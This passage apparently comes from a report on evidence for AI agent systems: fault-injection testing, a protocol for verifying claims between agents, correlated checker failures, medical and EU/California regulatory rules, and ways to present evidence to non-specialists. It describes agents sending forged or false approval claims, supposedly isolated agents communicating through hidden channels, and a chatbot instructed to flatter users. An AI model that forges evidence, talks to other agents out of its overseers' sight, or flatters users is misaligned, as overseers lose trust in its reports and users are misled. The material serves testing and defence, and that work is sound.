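The framework also tests how the system handles faults that testers introduce on purpose, such as time-outs, damaged data and outdated copies. In the invented trace below, the testers made the database return yesterday's status for a closed account.

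| Step | Agent | Action | Result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | Asks for the account's status | Request delivered | Passed |
| 2 | Records | Looks up the account | "Open", stamped yesterday | Passed: the agent may read the database |
| 3 | Planning | Approves a £40 refund, citing step 2 | Approval sent | Failed: the report is more than five seconds old |
| 4 | Payments | Orders the refund | Blocked | Failed: no valid approval |

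The trace shows that the fault entered at step 2 and first broke a rule at step 3. A log of payments alone would show at most a blocked order. But the checks depend on the time stamp, so if the old copy had carried the current time, every step would have passed and the money would have gone out.

Containment, as Paduraru and colleagues define it, requires more than blocking the payment. The system must also detect the fault within a set number of steps, respond within a further set number, and give the customer a final answer that satisfies all the rules. Testers can also use software to search for the smallest disturbance that causes a violation, so they don't have to think of every fault themselves.

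Testers can turn each failure they find into a regression test, which checks that a later version has not brought back an old fault. They save the random seed, the tools' responses and the injected faults, then replay the run after every change. Paduraru and colleagues define a regression rate as the share of previously passed tasks that the new version fails. This rate can reveal a problem that does not show up in the overall score. If the old version passed 190 of 200 tasks, and the new one fixes all ten failures but fails ten other tasks, the score is still 190, but the regression rate is 10 out of 190, or about 5 percent.

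Replay works best when the new version behaves much like the old one. If a new planning agent asks a question the old one never asked, the saved file will have no response, and the testers will need a simulated service as well as the recording. Paduraru and colleagues describe the method and its measures but report no experiments, so nobody yet knows how many joint failures it would find in practice.

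### Claims that need someone else's records

Agents also need evidence about one another while they work. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120 and says that a manager, Alice, has approved refunds of up to $200 for that order. A signature on the message would show who sent it, but not whether the sender's claim about Alice is true.

In Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), a separate service called the signer logs each agent's actions. The agent cannot write to the log, and a separate program runs the important actions and reports their results. When the agent makes a claim, it attaches the relevant log entries. The receiver's software then gives the claim one of three results:

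- Proven: a record written by someone other than the agent establishes exactly what the agent claims.
- Unproven: the evidence is missing, inconclusive or only the agent's own report.
- Failed: the evidence does not support the claim, or the claim or its evidence is invalid.

An agent chooses the names of its own actions, so it could ask Alice to approve reading a file, name that action "refund-81-approved", and later cite her approval as evidence that she had approved a refund. PCM therefore requires three linked records to support a claim of approval: her approval, the request she answered, and the decision that shows which tool the request concerned. The receiver can also require the approval to cover the current request, so that permission for a $5 refund cannot justify one for $50.

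Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 contained false claims or forged, reused or otherwise invalid evidence. Another 83 were honest, and the remaining 131 tested special cases, such as honest claims without their evidence.

| Messages | Accepted | Accepted but marked unproven | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 10 | 76 | 626 | 712 |
| Honest | 69 | 12 | 2 | 83 |

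The 76 unproven messages are harmless only if the receiver treats them as unconfirmed. A receiver that acted on every message it had not rejected would act on 86 false ones. A2A, a common protocol for messages between agents, does not check such claims, and the receiver using it accepted all 712. Ghosh also modelled six deployed protocols from their specifications, and these accepted between 504 and 712.

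PCM missed two of the targets Ghosh had set beforehand. One was to accept no false messages, but it accepted 1.4 percent of them. The other was to prove at least 99 percent of honest claims that had suitable evidence, but it proved 76 of 78. In the remaining two cases, the agent reached a website that returned "not found", which the log recorded as a failure. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the false messages, so the 1.4 percent rate is weak evidence of how often PCM would fail against real attackers.

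All ten false messages that PCM accepted relied on out-of-date evidence. In five, the agent cited a pass on a set of software tests, but someone had since changed the code and the tests had then failed. In the other five, the agent cited an old version of a file. The records were genuine, but like Monday's status report, they showed only that something had happened, not that it was still true.

A receiver can reduce this risk by refusing evidence older than a set limit. Ghosh has designed a new version in which the agent would have to include every record from its run since the event it cites, so it could not leave out a later failure. This version would not reveal a change made elsewhere, such as a customer closing her account by phone. PCM also has only four types of claim, covering tests, approvals, network connections and files, so the refund service would need a new type for account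 status. The receiver also has to trust the signer and the security of its key.

### Agents that are less independent than they look

The shop might add a second agent to check the planning agent's approvals. If each agent misses 1 percent of bad refunds and their errors are independent, both will miss only one bad refund in 10,000. If they run on the same model and tend to fail on the same cases, both could miss as many as one in 100. The shop would then pay for the second agent and feel safer, but that agent would catch almost none of the bad refunds the first one missed.

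Shared errors matter much less when every agent in a chain has to succeed. If three agents each succeed 99 percent of the time, the chain succeeds about 97 percent of the time when their failures are independent and 99 percent of the time when they always fail together. Bensalem and colleagues make this point when they call bounds that assume independence pessimistic. Their remark does not apply to backups and checkers, for which assuming independence is too optimistic.

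They suggest using different models for different layers but expect some shared errors to remain, because leading models learn from much of the same data. Hossain and colleagues' study of AI judges also found shared errors among models from different companies. Where possible, a check that uses no language model is a better safeguard.

The shop can measure the overlap directly. Suppose it gives both agents the same 2,000 refund requests, all of which they should refuse. Each agent wrongly approves 20, including 15 that both approve. The system-level record should report 15 joint failures in 2,000, or 0.75 percent. Multiplying the two 1 percent error rates would give 0.01 percent, which is 75 times too low.

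A claim that agents are isolated from one another also needs evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. A list of permitted messages shows what the designers intended, but agents could also communicate through any file, database or cache that one can change and another can read.

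Engineers can look for such channels by putting a distinctive phrase in one agent's memory and searching the other agents' transcripts for it. If the phrase turns up, a channel exists. A channel may also exist when the phrase doesn't turn up, because the agents may have had no reason to pass it on, so engineers should also inspect the permissions on every shared resource.

The same check should cover the test runs. The upper bound the shop calculated from R-0417 assumes that its simulated requests were independent. If an agent in one run could leave notes for agents in later runs, 2,000 clean results might reflect one early discovery about how the test worked. The shop should reset every shared store between runs and state in the record how it checked that the reset worked.

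## When regulators require evidence to be renewed

No regulator has to approve the refund service, so the shop can decide which records to renew when it replaces a model. Makers of medical software and developers of the most capable AI models have less freedom. The laws that apply to them differ on which changes require new evidence and who decides.

A hypothetical example illustrates the differences. A company sells hospitals an agent that asks emergency patients about their symptoms and recommends how urgently a doctor should see them. The agent runs on an outside supplier's language model, and the company wants to switch to the supplier's newest one.

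### Changes the FDA authorises in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software, before they go on sale. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. In December 2022, Congress allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

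The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan for an AI device should contain. The FDA reissued this final guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance that each should achieve. It also states how often the maker will make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
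- The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

The FDA recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Examples include retraining a model to make fewer errors, accepting images from a new type of scanner, and improving results for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The plan cannot change what the device is for.

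The protocol contains most of the detail. In it, the maker explains how it will collect new data, who will determine the right answers, and how it will keep the test cases from the people training the model. The maker also lists the parts of the software that retraining may alter, fixes the study design, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance, and describes how it will inform users and watch for problems after the release.

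The maker has to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, so a series of small declines should be noticed. If a version misses the criteria, the maker records the failure and does not release it. The maker may repeat the test if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when a test computer breaks down, but the use of this exception needs to be checked, because repeated testing can let a bad version through. A version that should fail, but has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, would pass at least once in ten attempts about 40 percent of the time.

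### When a change still needs a new submission

Before each release, the maker checks whether the plan lists the change and whether the maker followed the protocol, including its acceptance criteria. If so, the maker documents the change and releases it. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply, and they will probably require a new submission. The reissued guidance includes a flowchart for this decision (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

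FDA staff stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional, and the guidance itself is not binding. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, departing from it would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA could go to court to stop sales. Revising an authorised plan usually requires a new submission.

In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, and its maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The plan permits the change if the false-alarm rate falls significantly and the software's sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's.

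The FDA leaves the figures blank. Suppose the original version detects 90 percent of episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points. The maker tests each version on its own set of 2,000 episodes, and the retrained version detects 89.2 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.7 points worse to 1.1 points better. The retrained version meets the sensitivity condition because even the worst end of the interval is within the margin. A smaller test would make the condition harder to meet. With 500 episodes per version and the same percentages, the interval would extend to 4.6 points worse, and the retrained version would fail.

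In a second scenario, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this but must file a new submission, because the plan has no method for testing predictions. In another, the maker of ventilator software retrains its model as planned but has to determine the correct answers by a different standard from the one in its protocol. It also needs a new submission, however good the results are, because the FDA must have reviewed the method that produced them.

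The FDA does not intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan. A later submission should summarise them, and the device's labelling should describe them to users, but the full evidence stays in the maker's quality records.

### Model Reports under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Providers may meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice or show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, which could cause harm on a large scale. It does not cover AI systems that other companies build with these models.

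A provider that has signed the Code prepares a Safety and Security Model Report for each such model. The report contains:

- a description of the model, its behaviour and its expected uses
- the reasons why the provider considers the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- an account of how the provider identified, analysed and reduced the risks, with the results of its evaluations
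- any reports by outside evaluators
- any material changes to the wider risk landscape.

The second item is the most useful for deciding when to renew evidence, because the provider has to write down in advance what would undermine its argument. The evaluation results must come with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs per evaluation, and the regulator can ask for more. Five is very few, because if a tenth of the outputs had a fault that the scoring missed, all five samples would be free of it 59 percent of the time.

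Under Measure 7.6 of the chapter, the provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. Examples include further training, access to new tools, new uses of the model, a serious incident, and better evaluation methods. A report can therefore go out of date even if the model and its uses stay the same.

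| Event | Deadline in the Code |
|---|---|
| Release of a new model | Report due by release. If the regulator accepts that the provider is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days after an interim one |
| Deliberate change that requires an update | New risk assessment and updated report complete before the change reaches the market |
| Other grounds for an update | Within a reasonable time |
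| Provider confirms an updated report | Regulator gets access within five business days |
| Passage of time, for a provider's most capable models | Updated report at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model has not changed |

The regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, sees the whole report. The public gets at most a summary, which the provider must publish only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

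The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### "Substantial modification" of a high-risk system

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or decide the order in which emergency patients get care. These rules apply to the finished system. Before selling it, the provider must write technical documentation, then keep the documentation up to date and hold it for ten years in case national authorities ask to see it.

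Annex IV of the Act lists the documentation's contents, which include the system's purpose and version, the software and hardware it interacts with, its data and design, test reports signed and dated by the responsible people, the risk management process, a plan for monitoring the system in use, and the changes the provider makes to the system over its lifetime. This documentation is much closer than a Model Report to the evidence record and bill of materials that the refund service needs.

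The provider must also put the system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, and repeat it after any substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

Providers can therefore avoid some new assessments by planning ahead, much as they can in the US. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act says explicitly that changes are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. But for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it can write the plan, approve it and rely on it without outside review. Medical devices that already need certification by an outside body are an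 exception.

A customer can also become responsible for the evidence. If a hospital substantially modifies the triage agent itself, it takes on the provider's duties.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers should therefore check their deadlines against the law currently in force instead of the 2024 timetable.

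### California's transparency reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and state to what extent outside evaluators took part.

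The information that developers publish under California's law is less detailed than what the AI Office receives, but anyone can read it. The developer may include this information in a longer document, such as the system card that many companies already publish with a model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft policy for an imaginary company, shows that a developer can plan for both laws at once. It is based mainly on the EU Code and partly on the California law.

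### The triage agent gets a new model

In the US, the triage company would probably need a new submission unless its plan covered the change. The guidance has no example of swapping a language model. Its closest example is software that analyses photographs of skin lesions. The maker first tested it with a single camera, and the plan allows any phone or tablet whose camera meets a minimum specification. The maker can therefore add two phones without a new submission, but would need one to use a thermographic camera.

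The triage company might like a similar plan that allowed any language model above some minimum standard. A camera's specification indicates a good deal about the pictures it will take, but no specification for a language model shows how reliably it will recognise a stroke. The plan would therefore have to rely almost entirely on tests of the finished agent, which might miss a kind of error that the old model never made.

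In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA suggests testing the device as patients or doctors will use it, not just the language model, and repeating the same tests after a change. The FDA also asks how makers should handle changes made by the model's supplier. One idea is a confidential file in which the supplier would describe its model to the FDA and commit to giving notice of updates. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that suppliers have little incentive to disclose such information.

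The EU Code gives the triage company no new duties. The supplier must already have reported on the new model, but only the AI Office sees the full report, which covers large-scale dangers rather than missed strokes. The company can request the supplier's ordinary model documentation and should normally receive it within 14 days. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the documentation form lists the model's version, release date and training data, but no test results. California's law would also apply to the supplier, not the triage company.

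Swapping the model does not change the agent's purpose under the AI Act's high-risk rules. If the company did not plan for the swap, it therefore has to work out whether the new model affects compliance, for example with the requirement for appropriate accuracy. It can hardly do so without testing the new version, so it needs new evidence even to find out whether the law requires a new formal assessment.

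All of this depends on the company knowing about the swap. If the supplier replaces the model behind an alias without notice, the company has no reason to revisit its plan or its technical documentation. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, identifies the same gap in the FDA's quality rules. Under those rules, a design change triggers verification after release, but a generative AI device can drift without a design change.

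### What each regime standardises

| Regime | Who first judges a change | Content | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA plan | The maker, using a plan that the FDA has authorised | Recommended sections; the maker proposes tests and criteria, and the FDA reviews them | New evidence before each planned change |
| EU Code | The model's provider | Required topics for the Model Report | Before deliberate changes that require an update, and every six months for leading models |
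| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Required topics in Annex IV | Documentation always current; new assessment after a substantial modification |
| California | The model's developer | Short list of required topics | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |

None of the four prescribes a machine-readable format for individual test results. A company that sells the same triage agent in Europe and the US could reuse its data, but it would have to present the data differently to each regulator. Neither regulator could use software to determine which results predate the new model. A shared record format like Every Eval Ever could fill this gap without changing the legal tests, because the laws let companies choose how they store results.

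### Fixed triggers or the developer's judgement

Fixed triggers let a maker predict how much work and delay a change will involve. A maker with an authorised plan knows before retraining which tests it will run and whether it will have to wait for the FDA. But no list can include changes that nobody has foreseen, so the rules for unlisted changes matter a great deal.

Under the FDA's system, a manufacturer generally has to submit a significant change outside the plan to the regulator. Unexpected changes therefore get more scrutiny, but the review delays them. The intensive-care software that learned to predict instability might have saved lives in the time its maker spent preparing the new submission. Delay matters even more for products built on language models. If every model swap took three months to review and the supplier released a better model every three months, the triage agent would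 always run on an outdated one.

The Code leaves more to the provider's judgement. Unless a deadline applies, the provider has to renew its evidence only when it concludes that something has undermined its justification. This rule can cover dangers that a list of triggers would miss, such as a newly discovered way to get past a model's safeguards. However, the provider has a commercial reason to conclude that its justification still holds, and it may sincerely overrate its evidence. METR's reviewers, for example, found the evidence in Anthropic's Risk Report less convincing than the company did.

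Regular retesting is the best protection against unreported changes. If a supplier replaced a model without notice at a random time, a test run every six months would follow the change by three months on average. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares submissions to the FDA, suggested in 2024 that makers rerun a test every night, which would cut the delay to a day at most. Frequent tests need a strict threshold for raising an alarm. At the usual 5 percent significance level, nightly testing of an unchanged model would produce about 18 false alarms a year. A 0.1 percent level would reduce that to about one every three years, but the test would miss more small changes.

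The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before release covers only one version of a model. Lenz doubts that the FDA will go far, because her firm has found the agency reluctant to do so for other devices. Innolitics is right that an old study may reveal little about a new model, but monitoring finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it. Accepting more uncertainty is therefore easier to defend for an agent that drafts appointment letters than for one that decides which patients can wait.

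The FDA's default is the better starting point for the triage agent, combined with frequent retests to detect silent changes. Developers' judgement would also be easier to trust if regulators could see their decisions not to act. The Code requires a changelog for each updated Model Report, but a provider that decides against an update has nothing to enter in it. A regulator could ask for a one-line record of each decision, giving the change, the reason and the person responsible, and check a random sample each year.

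## Presenting evidence to people who are not specialists

A shop manager deciding which refunds need a manual check will probably read a label or short summary of record R-0417 rather than the record itself, with its 2,000 transcripts. The label or summary succeeds if she relies on the refund service where the evidence supports it and not elsewhere. Researchers call this calibrated reliance, or calibrated trust.

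Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, describe how people may avoid a system that deserves their trust or depend on one that doesn't. The paper draws on a model that separates how trustworthy a system is from how trustworthy it appears. People judge by cues, such as an accuracy figure or a seal, and a cue helps only if they notice it and interpret it correctly. In this model, actual trustworthiness also depends on the person's own standards, so the same service can be good enough for one person but not for another.

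Calibrated reliance is easy to confuse with understanding, satisfaction or increased trust. Readers can understand every sentence of a summary and still apply it to the wrong version of the service. They can like a misleading label because it saves time. Increased trust after reading is an improvement only if readers trusted the system too little before.

In a hypothetical experiment, three groups of staff decide which refund requests the service can handle without a manual check. The evidence supports relying on the service for only half of the requests. The other half includes requests from suspended accounts, on which nobody has tested the service.

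| What staff saw | Relied on the service when the evidence supported it | Relied on it when the evidence did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| A seal | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| A summary | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

The seal produces the most trust, so a survey that measured only trust would rank it first. But staff who saw the seal are no better at telling the two kinds of request apart than staff who saw nothing. The difference in the last column gives both mistakes equal weight, so a shop that loses more from a wrong refund than from a needless check should give the middle column more weight.

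### Evaluation Cards: four signals and two reader modes

The Evaluation Cards tool, which Reuel and colleagues used to audit public reporting, presents test results differently to different readers, much as Leahy and colleagues recommended for assurance cases. Its software calculates four signals about each result or benchmark.

| Signal | What it tells the reader | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
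| Reproducibility | Whether the basic settings for repeating the test are on record, and which are missing | Hardware and random seeds |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-field description is filled in | Whether the test was any good |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the result, and what risks the benchmark carries | Any check on how reporters describe their own ties to the developer |
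| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5 percent, and which settings differ | Whether chance explains the difference |

Readers can view the signals in two modes, which use the same records. Research mode gives the technical details. Summary mode, the default, is for regulators, policy staff and other non-technical readers. It adds short notes on what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

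When a result has a reproducibility gap, research mode lists the missing fields by name, such as "temperature" and "max_tokens" (the output length limit). Summary mode shows the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

That sentence is easier to read, but it means something different. The temperature and the output limit are not part of the prompt. A tester who published the exact prompt but forgot the temperature would still trigger the flag, and a reader of the summary would wrongly conclude that the prompt was missing. "The testers did not publish all the settings needed to repeat this test" would be just as plain and also true. Whoever simplifies a record has to check the new wording against the original.

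The signals also describe how well a result is documented, which is only part of what a non-specialist needs. R-0417 lists its temperature, output limit and tester, but a manager could not tell from these that the test left out accounts that close during a request. Reuel and colleagues deliberately do not judge whether a score is good enough for a particular use, because that depends on the use and the jurisdiction.

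They also don't assign letter grades or pass marks. They worry about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. But "93 percent complete" looks a lot like a grade, and they accept that they can't fully prevent this misreading.

### What interviews can show

Reuel and colleagues interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff between February and April 2026. The number of participants is given as 12 in the paper's main text and participant table, but as 10 in the abstract and the discussion of limitations. The team recruited them through its own networks, and most live in North America. Only two of the 12 people in the table had a purely policy role. The others ran, built or studied evaluations, so the interviews reveal more about specialists than about the intended readers of summary mode.

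All the policy participants wanted clear takeaways because policy staff have little time to piece together technical details, which is a good reason to have a summary mode. Feedback on the tool was generally positive, and one participant said of the time it saves, "it's huge." The interview guide also included prompts to think aloud while exploring the tool and to rate from 1 to 10 how well it met participants' needs. A systematic usability evaluation is still to come. The interviews show that people in the field like the tool, but they don't show that summary mode helps regulators make better decisions.

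In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) studied a much shorter format, their AI labels modelled on the European Union's energy labels. The labels use colours to rate a model's accuracy, speed, energy use and robustness, and combine the ratings into an overall score. The team interviewed 16 people who had answered a public call. Three described themselves as experts, eight as engineers, four as users of AI services and one as a beginner. Five had worked with at least one of the researchers before.

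Each participant saw labels for two image-recognition models, then compared the label format with a research paper, a model card, a blog article and other reports. They liked the labels mainly because they were quick to use. One said a label "helps me to land on a decision immediately", and another said the labels reminded them of shopping for a washing machine.

Many of them also misread the labels or found them confusing. The researchers counted 20 remarks showing confusion about the overall score, 18 about robustness, 15 about accuracy and 14 about the colours, though one person could account for several remarks. One participant took robustness to mean that the model rarely hallucinates, or makes things up, but on this label it meant that the model performs well on deliberately altered images.

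An immediate decision based on that misunderstanding would be worse than a slow one. The interviews recorded attitudes, not decisions, so they cannot show how often people would decide this way. The confusion is still worrying, because 15 of the 16 participants had practical experience with AI and the public would probably find the terms harder.

The label's contents also affected what people considered important. Participants talked more about energy use after seeing it on the label than when describing their needs earlier in the interview. A label's designer therefore influences which properties readers weigh, and readers may not consider a property that the label omits.

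### Explained verification results at Bosch

*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) also checked whether people got the right answer. The study, at the engineering company Bosch, began with a survey of 41 of the company's automotive engineers. Most found formal notation hard to understand, and 23 thought that making it easier would definitely increase the use of formal methods.

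Thirteen engineers who knew some formal methods then took a before-and-after test. They worked with a model checker, a program that checks whether a mathematical model of a system meets its specification. If the model does not, the program prints a counterexample, a sequence of states that ends in a violation. The raw output is a long logical formula followed by lists of variables.

In the first round, the engineers used this raw output to find a fault in the design of an airbag system. They then watched a video about a method for explaining counterexamples, and used such an explanation to find a fault in a power steering system. The explanation named the conflicting requirements in near-ordinary English, highlighted the faulty state and gave the value the system should have had there.

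| Result among 13 engineers | Raw output | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the inconsistent specifications | 4 | 9 |
| Identified some of them | 1 | 4 |
| Gave a wrong answer or none | 8 | 0 |
| Gave the correct cause | 4 | 11 |
| Proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |
| Agreed that the format gave them confidence | 6 | 13 |

The improvement is large, and it came on the system that more of the engineers found difficult. But there was no control group, so some of the improvement may come from practice in the first round. The explanation named the inconsistent specifications, which made the question about them much easier. The correct fixes are better evidence of understanding, because the engineers had to work those out themselves.

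After reading the explanation, all 13 people agreed that it made them more confident, although only nine had identified every inconsistent specification. The two confidence figures are not quite comparable, because the first question was whether the output made people "confident" and the second was whether the explanation made them "more confident". Even so, a format can raise people's confidence when their answers are still incomplete.

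Kaleeswaran and colleagues did not include a wrong explanation. An engineer who copies a correct explanation will give the same answer as one who checks it, so the study could not show who relied on the explanations too much. The participants were also specialists compared with the shop manager. The study supports translating formal results into ordinary language, but it does not show that this would work for people with no training.

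### Seals, proofs and warnings

In the winter of 2024–25, Tausch and colleagues asked 520 members of the public in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. The first group got an automated adviser with no information about its quality. The second got one with a seal from TÜV, an inspection body that Germans know from car safety checks, and the third got one described as proved correct by mathematical methods. The fourth got a certified human adviser.

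| Average for automated advisers | No assurance | Seal | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |
| Amount invested | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |

Neither the seal nor the proof significantly changed trust or the amount invested. The median investment was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 in the other two groups, but chance could easily explain this difference (p = 0.42 in a rank-based test).

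Telling people that computer-checked proofs guaranteed the adviser's correct functioning did significantly raise their feeling that they understood it, even though the description did not explain how it chose investments. Readers' feeling of being informed is therefore a poor measure of how much they have learned.

People who read about the proof and invested no more than before may have judged it correctly rather than failed to appreciate it. The proved property was that the adviser took clients' preferences and goals into account, which does not guarantee a profit. The experiment had no correct amount to invest, so it could measure whether assurance increases reliance but not whether that reliance was well calibrated. Participants were also investing imaginary money.

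Participants then learned that their investments had either gained 10 percent a year for five years or lost 3 percent. These results affected their trust much more than the seal or the proof did, even though the description attributed them partly to market conditions. Readers of a verification summary may react the same way to one well-publicised failure, whatever the test record shows.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on decisions closer to everyday life. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot they had instructed to take the person's side. Some people saw no label, some saw a banner that said only that the chatbot was an AI, and others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Some of these warnings also included a sentence about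 harm to relationships and well-being.

The banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the measure. The warnings did not significantly change how much people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

This is good evidence that lower trust need not mean better judgement, but the contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The two explicit warnings reduced people's confidence that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 reduction in one measure of trust. The researchers had decided in advance to rule out a useful effect only if the confidence interval excluded improvements of 0.15 or more, and only one of the four results for the explicit warnings met that standard. The warnings therefore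 have at most a small effect on judgement, but the experiment can't establish that they have none.

Every chatbot in the experiment flattered users, so caution was always the right response. Measuring calibration would require showing some participants the same warning above a chatbot that gave balanced advice, because a warning that made people ignore good advice as often as bad would not help them.

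The wording of a favourable label can also create impressions that the evidence does not justify. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of specific scenarios, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, although no test of a car's software could establish benevolence.

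### Tables, diagrams and formal logic

An assurance case has to show how the evidence fits together, which a seal cannot do. Engineers often draw it as a diagram, but four of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed had negative opinions of structured notations. One complained that details of the notation distract from the argument.

Researchers have tested how well people understand a related kind of document, the security risk assessment. *Model comprehension for security risk assessment* reports that people extracted information more accurately from tables than from diagrams in simple tasks and some complex ones. A reviewer asked whether the tasks favoured tables, which is a fair concern because tables are good for looking up entries.

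The result may not carry over to assurance cases. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi describe the diagrams in the earlier student experiments as iconic, and set out to test whether text labels would make such diagrams easier to understand. The boxes in an assurance-case diagram already contain full sentences. The reader also has a different task, because she must follow how the claims are supported and notice where that support fails. The shop could compare formats by giving some readers its case as a diagram and others the same case as an indented list, then asking both groups which assumption has no evidence.

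Writing the argument in formal logic is harder to justify for a general audience. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 20 papers that proposed doing this and found that none gave substantial evidence for the benefits it claimed. He also warned that formal logic could limit the readership to people trained to read it. Managers who approve changes to a system need to understand the argument too. A company can keep a formal version for software to check, but it should not expect that version to persuade anyone outside the field.

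### One grade or several layers

Designers disagree about how much to show readers. A single grade or seal takes seconds to read and leaves the technical judgement to someone qualified to make it. A layered summary starts with a few plain sentences and lets readers open more detail. It can show the scope and gaps of the evidence, but it takes more time and effort.

Supporters of seals are right that most readers have little time. The policy staff interviewed about Evaluation Cards said so, and participants in the label study valued speed above almost everything else. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71 percent of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. Such answers need caution, because the seal in their own experiment had no significant effect on what people did.

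The evidence against seals is that readers can misunderstand what they cover. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal that covered online shops' business and security practices. Consumers who saw it expected better products, although the seal did not cover product quality. A seal on the refund service could easily cause the same mistake. If the shop earned it for refusing refunds to closed accounts, customers might assume that the service also calculates refunds correctly.

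Combining several results into one grade hides the differences between them. If a service scores 100 each for speed, energy use and accuracy but 40 for refusing closed accounts, its average is 85. Another service that scores 85 on all four gets the same grade. An insurer would care a great deal about the difference but could not see it from the grade.

A seal also sets the same acceptable level of risk for every reader. Suppose a certifier awards it to any refund service that wrongly pays at most one in 1,000 requests on closed accounts. A small shop with 50 such requests a year could expect at most one wrong payment every 20 years. A marketplace with 200,000 could expect up to 200 a year. The seal would be accurate for both, but only the small shop could safely let the certifier decide whether the risk is acceptable.

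Layered summaries also have a weakness, because many readers will stop at the top layer. If the main gap in the evidence appears only on the third screen, those readers will miss it, just as they would with a seal. These studies do not settle the dispute, because none of them compared the decisions non-specialists made using a seal with those made using a layered summary of the same evidence.

A seal makes sense where one authority can set the use, the standard and the version for everybody, and can withdraw the seal when the product changes. Few AI services meet those conditions now. A layered summary is better for the refund service, as long as the first layer contains the most important limits. A seal can still show who checked the evidence, provided the exact claim and version appear next to the logo.

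### A plain summary for the refund service

The invented summary below presents record R-0417 in about 120 words. It would be the top layer, with a link to the full record.

> **Refunds to closed accounts: test of version 3.2, 3 November 2026**
>
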